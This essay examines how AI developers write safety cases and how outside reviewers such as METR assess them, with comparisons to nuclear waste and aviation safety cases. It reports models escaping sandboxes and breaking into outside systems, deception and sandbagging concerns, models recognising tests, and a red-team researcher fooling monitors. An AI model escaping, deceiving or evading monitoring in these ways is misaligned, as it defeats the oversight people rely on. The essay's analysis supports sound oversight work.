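The November post also describes a second escape. On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

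The monitoring had improved by then. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the system had to catch.

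OpenAI has now published its guidelines, a general account of its safeguards and some details of incidents. It doesn't appear to have published a finished safety case for any training run, or any of the dissents. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many runs have had a case, how good the arguments were, or whether a leader has ever used the veto. Some of this may become clearer soon. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases".

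### Incidents, documents and people

The dates suggest that incidents and growing capabilities changed OpenAI more than safety cases did. The August pauses and the new monitoring came before the guidelines, and an escape caused the September halt. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at about the time it published the guidelines, but the guidelines didn't cover release decisions. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because of poor results in internal tests, where the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised.

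Safety cases could still help to preserve these changes, much as Karnofsky says a published report did for Anthropic's filters. Monitoring that adds 20 per cent to a computing bill will look expensive after a year without incidents, but it would be harder to cut if a written safety argument depended on it. This is plausible, but the practice is too new for anyone to have seen it happen at OpenAI.

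The exercise also depends on staff who are willing to object. Around the time of the guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one called the firings pretextual, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include an open culture of discussion with outside researchers. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the firings. But if employees are afraid to speak, one who is asked to write a dissent against a senior colleague's training run may well understate their objections.

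David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the same period. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. His experience suggests that a company can publish a long series of safety reports while the person in charge of writing them becomes convinced that the company isn't being careful enough. It doesn't prove that safety cases will fail, because Robinson's reports accompanied launches and didn't have to justify a training run.

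## Outside review and how much credibility it adds

METR has been Anthropic's main outside reviewer. In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed every time that the catastrophic risk in question was low or very low. It found Anthropic's arguments less convincing, and in May 2026 it found that the company's evidence didn't establish the conclusion. How much reassurance these reviews offer depends partly on what Anthropic let METR see and publish, and those terms changed a great deal within a year.

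### How METR reviewed the pilot

The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft that showed which passages it planned to remove. A few METR employees had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The two organisations discussed the report in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also handed over its internal reviewers' draft, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

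An outsider can't reconstruct in two months how a company trained a model, so METR used its assurance checklist, in which Anthropic had to confirm or deny each assumption with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model trying to do badly on tests during training. METR may not publish the answers, or even reveal which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

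METR asked Anthropic follow-up questions on five subjects, and it could check some answers better than others. It asked how Anthropic knew its monitors were accurate, and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. Anthropic supplied evidence on both. Anthropic also explained how it had estimated the increase in computing power between models, but METR couldn't verify the figures directly. The fourth question, about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, led to the correction that changed parts of the report. Finally, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it depended on, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its policy on sabotage risks.

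METR also wanted to check whether the checklist answers were true, so it got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and that employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

One interview is very little evidence. If one in three knowledgeable employees would spot a false answer, a single interview would miss it two times in three. Ten interviews would miss it only about 2 per cent of the time, assuming METR picked the employees at random.

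Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the argument. METR found the redactions small and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Most concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's conclusions were how much more computing power Opus 4 had taken than its predecessor and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public report what kind of information it had withheld in both cases. Readers still can't see these details, but they know that an outside reviewer has looked at them.

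A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic would use this right to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review. This worked well, but an informal understanding protects a reviewer only as long as the company chooses to respect it.

### What METR still disputed

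METR called an issue critical if it was likely to affect the report's main conclusion, and significant if it only made one of the claims meaningfully less certain. None of the 23 issues in the earlier version of its review was critical, nor were any of the 12 in the published version. Some of the 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

The main disagreement was still about misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down, which METR called "instinctual". Because of this disagreement, METR only "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals, though it fully agreed that the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

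Some of the minor issues also weaken evidence that looked fairly good in the pilot. Anthropic had been reassured by exercises in which its auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into models. METR wasn't surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, and rare or subtle ones would be a much harder test. METR also doubted Anthropic's argument that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak. Such a model might do so to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, and wait for a better opportunity.

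### Four more reviews

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received in February and one of a revised version. It recommended that readers start with the first. Publishing both is useful because a review of only the final draft gives the company credit for an argument that the reviewer helped to repair.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. The tests had also missed some mild misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed other things. METR admitted that its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

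That admission is awkward because a company can't use evidence from a model's public release to decide whether to release it. An absence of known incidents is also only as reassuring as the search for them was thorough. In January, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's real systems. Nobody noticed until August, when Anthropic came across the records while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The break-in happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but METR might well have been less comfortable if it had known.

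The May review was harsher. It covered the February Risk Report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no", an error that can matter in a survey of 20 people, where each response is worth 5 percentage points.

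METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up human researchers could also be dangerous. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any important field.

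The section failed as a safety case because the reviewer, METR, had to supply a better argument than the developer's. Anyone who read only METR's conclusion that the risk was very low would have missed this.

METR called the October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August Risk Report relatively lightweight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

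For the November review, METR had a private version of the same Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since a model should set off an early warning before it becomes very dangerous. The review came out almost four months after the date it assessed, which is slow for an early warning.

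### How independent METR has been

METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic. It published the survey mistake and told readers that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. As one would hope, it also grew more critical of the reasoning as the models became more capable.

On the other hand, METR has accepted the overall conclusion every time. The risks may have been low, in which case an honest reviewer should have agreed. So the record shows METR can criticise an argument in public, but it doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded a model was too dangerous to use.

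A veto makes this harder to judge. Suppose that one risk report in ten seriously understates the danger, and that a competent reviewer would notice this 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the reviewer is free to publish and endorses a report, the chance that the report understates the danger falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent:

0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

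Now suppose that the reviewer worries about a veto and softens half of its unfavourable verdicts into endorsements. An endorsement then lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent:

0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06.

If a company can veto publication of an outside review, an endorsement is worth much less even if the company never uses the veto, because the reviewer may soften criticism to get the review published. A published endorsement from a reviewer who refuses to soften anything keeps its full value. But the company can then suppress the bad reviews, and the public won't know whether a missing review is late, cancelled or damning.

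METR partly solves this by stating at the start of its reviews what the company could redact or block. That doesn't help when a review is never published. Publicly announcing each review when it begins would help, because people would then notice if it never appeared.

### Producing evidence as well as checking it

All these reviews started from something Anthropic had written. In such a review, METR can find a bad inference or a miscounted survey, but it may never consider a danger that Anthropic left out. METR has also increasingly made its own assessments. In its *Progress Report* (2025), covering that autumn, METR said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term, industry-wide risk from losing control of AI.

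Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this is the more urgent job. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would like outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them, and then to publish as much of the evidence as they can so that others can reach their own conclusions.

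A reviewer can't properly check a vague claim, but Anthropic's arguments have been specific enough for METR to find real mistakes in them. A written argument also commits the company to claims that later evidence can contradict. Reviewing the argument and testing the model help each other. METR could reach a verdict in May only because it had tested the model itself.

METR's first attempt at a broader assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with the risk that AI agents inside these companies start running without permission. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public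 evidence could appear in the public one.

One experiment taught METR things it couldn't have learned by reading Anthropic's description of its monitors. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, which do much of their planning in writing, would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A model that could plan an attack without writing anything down might not find it so hard.

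The four-company pilot had a silent exit option, so a company could leave without METR announcing it. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, the public would have seen a report on four fairly careful companies and had no reason to suspect that others had left. There is no sign that any company did leave, but a silent exit wouldn't produce one. The option may have been a reasonable concession to get rivals to try something new. If METR repeats the exercise, it would be much better to name the participants at the start.

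METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and published its report in August 2026. Cotra says the team described its methods in an appendix but didn't share its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can. If so, the public doesn't have to rely much on METR's or OpenAI's judgement.

### When the evidence is redacted

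METR fell well short of that in its November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its main estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the uncertainty range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Readers trying to narrow that range couldn't see much of the material METR had used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. He notes that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress down.

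Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, and had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would give away commercial secrets and increase the danger by showing other developers how to go faster.

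The second reason, safety, is a good one in principle, because a study of what makes AI research faster could easily serve as instructions for speeding it up. But the two reasons nearly always apply to the same passages, since anything that would help a rival go faster is also worth money to Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed a passage for safety alone.

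METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. This gives readers some idea of how much they are taking on trust. They had to take very little on trust in the 2025 review, because only two sets of redacted details mattered, but a lot in the November study, even though METR had far better access. Deeper access tends to increase how much readers must take on trust, because the most informative evidence is often the most secret.

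### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic's general approach is to show the withheld information to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

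Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both negotiated for significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of access. The table compares them with the terms of METR's earlier work.

| Review | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Who chose the reviewer |
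|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, written answers, one staff interview | After Anthropic's check | Anthropic could remove confidential material; it removed nothing | Anthropic |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | A public report, after private ones | Each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish | METR ran it; companies chose whether to join |
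| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic could redact anything; it redacted nothing | Anthropic |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Private Risk Report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | METR could publish its conclusions | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this | Anthropic |
| First tier, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval | Anthropic |
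| Second tier | More information | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | Anthropic |
| Third tier, METR since October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge redactions publicly | Anthropic |

Even in the third tier, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. But METR's team has company laptops and desks, so it can investigate a suspicion without waiting for Anthropic to answer a formal request.

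SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic keeps the right to approve the whole review, so it can stop SecureBio from saying even in general terms that the safeguards are inadequate. A detailed public account of a hole in the safeguards could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could address that risk by redacting only the details. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once this review is finished.

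Anthropic can also change these arrangements. Version 3.0 of its policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, a phrase Mowshowitz highlights. The binding requirement covers a narrower set of reports. No American law yet requires an outside audit, though an Illinois law will from 2028.

### Who picks and pays the reviewer

The last column of the table is the least encouraging, because a reviewer that Anthropic can drop has a reason to soften its criticism. A company that wants an easy review could also keep trying reviewers until it found a lenient one.

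The problem is worse when a developer pays its own evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to attack its newest models, test its safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic whatever its evaluators find. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially.

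Anthropic concedes much of this, saying in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pool of companies or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. That is a fair reason to start without either, and banks and public companies have long paid their own auditors. But those auditors work to established standards, and Stanciuc notes that no standards yet exist for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

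METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't seem short of money. But it still depends on companies for access, which is why the right to publish without their approval matters so much. Under the new terms, Anthropic could decline to invite METR back, but it couldn't stop METR from publishing what it had already found.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. A company would then get less benefit from hiring a lenient evaluator, because others could see that its investigation was weak. This is probably the best protection available without a regulator, but it works badly when the company has redacted the evidence.

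### Six people inside a frontier developer

Some practitioners doubt that METR's team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas METR's employees have to read many internal documents while designing their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems wherever they have time to look and to miss others, but he would still rather have them there than not.

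The scale of the records supports him. In Anthropic's wider search for cybersecurity incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. Six people each reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 13 working years. Anthropic used Claude instead. METR can use AI too, but if it relied on Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude, it might share any blind spots Anthropic has.

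A small team can still do a lot if it chooses well what to examine. It can notice that a claim depends on an unchecked assumption, or try to fool a monitor, without reading every transcript. Because the company can't be sure where the team will look, it also has a reason to put everything in order. The fourth cybersecurity incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing material for METR, before METR had found anything. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

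More outside review would require more evaluators with the right skills, who would also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information. But an organisation with employee-level access to several frontier developers would be a very attractive target, and one serious leak could make every developer more reluctant to give outsiders access.

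## Trial safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have also written safety arguments as rehearsals, usually with more help than Anthropic had. The company that plans to bury Sweden's nuclear waste published a trial assessment more than four years before its licence application, and two regulators told it in detail what was wrong. British regulators examine reactor designs before anyone has to apply to build one. European air traffic planners had to show that aircraft could fly closer together and still meet an agreed numerical safety target. In all three cases, the people making the argument knew who would judge the final version and roughly what it had to prove.

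### Safety cases in British nuclear licensing

Britain's nuclear licensing system grew out of the fire at the Windscale reactor in October 1957, which spread radioactive material over the countryside. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is still the basis of the system. A company needs a site licence to build or run a civil reactor, and the regulator attaches standard conditions to each licence. Condition 14 requires the company to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases.

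Elsewhere, companies often only had to follow detailed design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt those rules, because a company could follow them without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. Safety cases then spread to other industries, including offshore oil.

A British operator with an inadequate safety case may have to stop work, which could be very expensive if the plant is already built. Companies therefore have good reason to find weaknesses in their argument while the design is still cheap to change.

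### Sweden's rehearsal for a waste repository

SKB, owned by Sweden's nuclear power companies, plans to bury spent fuel in copper canisters about 500 metres deep in solid rock. Each canister has an iron insert for strength. A layer of bentonite clay, called the buffer, surrounds the canister, swelling when wet and keeping flowing water away from the copper. The canisters should contain the fuel for hundreds of thousands of years, and if one fails, the clay and rock should slow the escape of radioactive material.

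In November 2006 SKB gave the regulators SR-Can, a trial assessment of how safe the repository would be after closure at either of two candidate sites. The main report and its nine main references came to almost 3,000 pages. SKB originally intended SR-Can to support an application for the plant that would seal the canisters, but a change of plan left it with no formal role, according to *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can* (Dverstorp and Strömberg, 2008). It became a preliminary version of SR-Site, the assessment SKB would need for its application to build the repository. SKB wanted a first estimate of how safe the sites were, guidance for its engineers, and a discussion with the regulators about what their rules meant.

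Sweden's nuclear inspectorate and its radiation protection authority, then separate bodies, reviewed SR-Can together. They could judge it against an existing limit, under which the yearly risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group must not exceed one in a million. SKB explains that "harm" means cancer and hereditary effects, and that the limit corresponds to about 1 per cent of Sweden's natural background radiation.

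The regulators apply this limit strictly for roughly the first 100,000 years. For later periods, they consider a strict comparison meaningless, because nobody can predict the climate or people's habits that far ahead. SKB must still estimate the risk for up to a million years, but it must also use other indicators, such as how well each barrier works, and show that it has limited and delayed releases as far as reasonably possible.

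The review was practice for the regulators too. They wanted to build up a team of outside experts for the real application and try out their own computer models. Three international groups reviewed SKB's use of data from the sites, its engineered barriers and its general method. The groups sent SKB written questions and followed them up at a hearing in March 2007. The regulators also invited comments from the two municipalities that might host the repository and from two environmental organisations. The environmental organisations received money from Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund, whereas critics of an AI developer's safety report usually have to find their own funding.

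Because no licence depended on SR-Can, the regulators examined it less thoroughly than they would a real application. They checked the quality of the documents by sampling and took no position on the calculated risks or on which site was better. SKB learned a lot about how to make its argument but didn't get advance approval of the conclusion.

### What the regulators criticised

Dverstorp and Strömberg report that SKB's method broadly complied with the rules but needed more work in places. They had four other main criticisms:

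- SKB's quality assurance wasn't good enough for a licence application.
- SKB didn't know enough about a few processes that could greatly affect the risk, such as erosion of the clay buffer.
- It needed to show that it could really manufacture and install the parts of the repository in the condition that its calculations assumed.
- It needed to say more about the chance of an early leak.

The complaint about quality was partly that the work was hard for others to follow. SKB had aimed to let outsiders repeat all the important analyses. The regulators reproduced important parts of the calculations of how radioactive material would spread, but insufficient and sometimes incorrect documentation hindered them, and they had to ask SKB for missing information. They also found that SKB had excluded some processes from the analysis based on loose judgements that they couldn't easily check.

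SKB's central result, a graph of risk over time, indicated that some canisters would fail before the next ice age, but SKB concluded in its own analysis of possible futures that none would.

The most serious gap in knowledge concerned erosion of the buffer. Fresh meltwater from a future ice sheet might seep down and carry the clay away, leaving the copper exposed to flowing water. SKB had identified this problem itself and called its model very preliminary. The regulators asked whether erosion could also happen much earlier, in an ordinary climate with no ice sheet, which SKB hadn't dealt with.

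SKB had calculated the probability that part of a canister's insert would buckle under the weight of a thick ice sheet. For one reference design it was about one in a billion at a pressure of 44 megapascals. At 50 megapascals it rose to one in 10,000, and if the insert was also 5 millimetres off centre, buckling was practically certain. But a canister that buckles in one place doesn't leak. In crushing tests on two shortened, full-diameter canisters, one was still watertight when the test stopped at 130 megapascals, and the other broke at 139, about three times the design pressure. The regulators concluded that they could learn little about the risk of a leak from these probabilities, and asked SKB to analyse the canister up to the point where it would break, allowing for manufacturing defects.

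### What SKB changed

SKB copied the regulators' detailed comments into a working document, marked 341 numbered items that needed attention, and wrote an answer under each. Early versions helped SKB plan SR-Site. *SKB's handling of the regulatory review of the safety assessment SR-Can* (Hedin 2011) is the final version, which SKB kept as an internal document but gave to the regulator on request.

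Some answers describe large pieces of work. SKB had internal and external auditors check its quality assurance, and it required authors to assess the quality of every data source they used. It wrote a separate production report for each engineered barrier, describing how it would make and check the barrier. It also ran a research project on erosion and built a new model of how the clay might wash away.

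The regulators' question about an ordinary climate led SKB to change its analysis. In SR-Site, SKB concluded that erosion in such a climate would add to the total loss of clay. Hedin also admits that SKB had discussed an engineering solution to erosion but had found no robust one by spring 2011. SKB applied for the licence anyway, with erosion included in its calculations.

SKB promised less in other answers. It responded to a series of complaints about confusing figures and labels by saying that stricter quality rules were meant to prevent such problems. The regulators had also found inconsistent assumptions across modelling studies. Hedin concedes that some inconsistency remained because SKB ran the studies in parallel, and says this affected how readers would receive the report but not the overall results. At item 328, where the regulators had found a table of logarithms hard to read,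 SKB disagreed and replied that people commonly express that quantity in logarithms.

This item-by-item record is much easier to check than the evidence about what Anthropic's pilot changed. Anyone with the document can pick a criticism, read SKB's answer and look for the promised change in SR-Site. METR found fewer problems in Anthropic's final report than in the draft, but nobody has published a similar list showing what happened to each problem.

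The rehearsal also made SKB's schedule look optimistic. The regulators remarked that SKB's own list of remaining work was very long, and the municipality of Oskarshamn warned the company not to put the timetable ahead of a complete, good-quality assessment. SKB had planned to apply in late 2009. It did not publish SR-Site, which had a main report of almost 900 pages, until March 2011.

The real review was more extensive. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which had replaced the two older regulators, engaged about 30 outside experts or organisations (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014, *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*). The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) also sent a team of ten international specialists, who could have no conflicts of interest with SKB. The regulator handled all contact between the team and SKB. METR, by contrast, discussed the pilot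 with Anthropic in a shared Slack channel, which is quicker but makes it easier for the two sides to grow comfortable with each other. SKB was pleased to report that the international team had found its method mature and innovative, and added that the team wanted more research in several areas.

The decision was slow and difficult even after a good rehearsal. In their review of SR-Can, the regulators asked for more experiments on how the copper might corrode. A Swedish environmental court was still worried about corrosion in 2018, when it advised the government on the application. The government approved the repository in January 2022, more than 15 years after SR-Can.

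### Britain's voluntary design assessment

Britain has offered this kind of early review since 2007 through its Generic Design Assessment. A company that wants to sell a reactor design can submit a safety case for it before anyone applies for a licence to build it at a particular site. The law does not require this, and the company pays for the regulators' time.

The original procedure had four steps. After preparation, the regulators looked at the vendor's claims, then its arguments, and finally its detailed evidence. A vendor could therefore learn that a basic claim was unacceptable before spending years collecting evidence for it. Regulators have since reduced the procedure to three steps. At the end, the nuclear regulator can issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, and the relevant environmental regulator gives its own verdict. A future operator still needs a site licence and a safety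 case for its own site before building.

The first design to finish the review was the UK EPR, a large French reactor submitted by EDF and Areva. In 2009 the British regulator objected to its control systems. The computers that ran the plant from day to day were closely connected to those meant to shut it down in an emergency, so one fault might have disabled both. French and Finnish regulators shared the concern, and the three published a joint statement that November. The companies separated the systems better and added a simpler safety system that doesn't depend on computers.

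An AI company has much the same problem if its tests and monitoring miss the same failures. The regulators could insist on a change because nobody had yet built the reactor in Britain, and a future operator would need their approval.

In December 2011 the regulators gave the design interim acceptance, with 31 issues still to resolve, including the lessons of that year's accident at Fukushima. They gave final acceptance a year later. EDF is now building two of these reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

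Interim acceptance would be useful for AI. The regulators could say publicly that the design was broadly acceptable but hadn't yet passed. METR also listed unresolved issues when it endorsed Anthropic's conclusions, but Anthropic didn't need to resolve any of them to keep selling the model.

### Flying closer together over Europe

Until 24 January 2002, controllers in most of Europe kept high-flying aircraft at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters in the 1960s weren't accurate enough at high altitude for a smaller gap. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, planned for forty countries to halve the distance to 1,000 feet on that day, between altitudes of 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Kelly reported in *Flight International* that this would create six new flight levels and let some parts of the sky take about 20 per cent more traffic.

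EUROCONTROL wrote a safety case before the change. A paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, lists the case's main elements as a study of what could go wrong, calculations of collision risk, and a safety plan from each country. *The Generic Safety Argument* (Fowler, 2008), a set of training slides, rearranges the case for teaching into four claims: that EUROCONTROL had specified a safe system, that countries would put it into practice as specified, that the changeover itself would be safe, and that monitoring would continue to show that the system was safe.

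"Safe" meant that all causes of vertical collision together could produce no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. If aircraft spent ten million hours a year at these altitudes, that would allow one fatal accident every 20 years. Technical errors, such as an altimeter showing the wrong height, could account for at most half of this rate, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The change also could not increase the overall risk of a mid-air collision, and EUROCONTROL had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Without these last two conditions, a planner could meet the numerical limit and still make flying more dangerous than before.

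The planners had evidence from real use and from simulations. Aircraft had been flying 1,000 feet apart vertically over the North Atlantic for about four years, and EUROCONTROL ran simulations of 11 important areas of European airspace over five years. Germany and Austria let their controllers use the smaller distance before the official date, according to Aviation Today (2002). Pilots worried about turbulence from aircraft just above them, so EUROCONTROL began collecting reports of it in August 2000 and had 24 by July 2001.

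EUROCONTROL's programme followed ICAO guidance and the organisation's own safety principles, and its safety case was not a licence application. The case was due to go to EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission in May 2001 and to its governing council in July for the decision to go ahead. Because a real decision depended on it, the case was less of a rehearsal than SR-Can. It was still a trial in the sense that it came before safety cases became the standard approach for all European air traffic programmes. Another ICAO paper on that approach gives this case as the example.

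When a decision depends on a safety case, the case can also put pressure on the companies whose work it relies on. Kelly reported that EUROCONTROL considered finishing the case in time one of the three main risks to the programme. According to FlightGlobal, the council also worried that the case might no longer hold if too few aircraft had approved equipment by the following March, and the operators of 40 per cent of aircraft had not yet submitted plans. EUROCONTROL responded by briefing operators and contacting them directly.

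### A safeguard the case left out

In July 2002, six months after the change, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both carried collision-avoidance equipment, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. The passenger jet's equipment told its crew to climb, but they followed a controller's order to descend. The cargo plane's crew also descended, following their equipment's instruction.

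The smaller distance between flight levels didn't cause the accident, but the collision raised doubts about the safety case. EUROCONTROL had left collision-avoidance equipment out of its main risk calculation, arguing that this was cautious because the equipment could only reduce the risk. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, objected that the equipment had contributed to danger in some real situations, including a near miss over Switzerland in September 2000. He argued that EUROCONTROL had at most shown that aircraft without the equipment would meet the target, although most aircraft had to carry it.

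An invented example shows why the omission matters. Call the average risk of collision in an encounter without the equipment 1. Say the equipment lowers it to 0.1 in 99 encounters out of 100, but in the hundredth it confuses the crews and raises it to 100. The average risk is then:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.099.

The equipment helps in nearly every encounter but still makes flying slightly more dangerous overall. If it raised the risk only to 20 in the hundredth encounter, the average would fall to about 0.3. Ladkin argued that someone had to list the different kinds of encounter and do this calculation, and that EUROCONTROL hadn't. He didn't claim that the real total was above the target.

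Ladkin reports in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that EUROCONTROL's managers met him that November and told him he had misunderstood both their argument and the data behind it. He does seem right that an average can hide dangerous exceptions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that an extra safeguard can only help. For instance, an automatic monitor might make human reviewers less careful, so a safety case that left out the monitor wouldn't necessarily be cautious.

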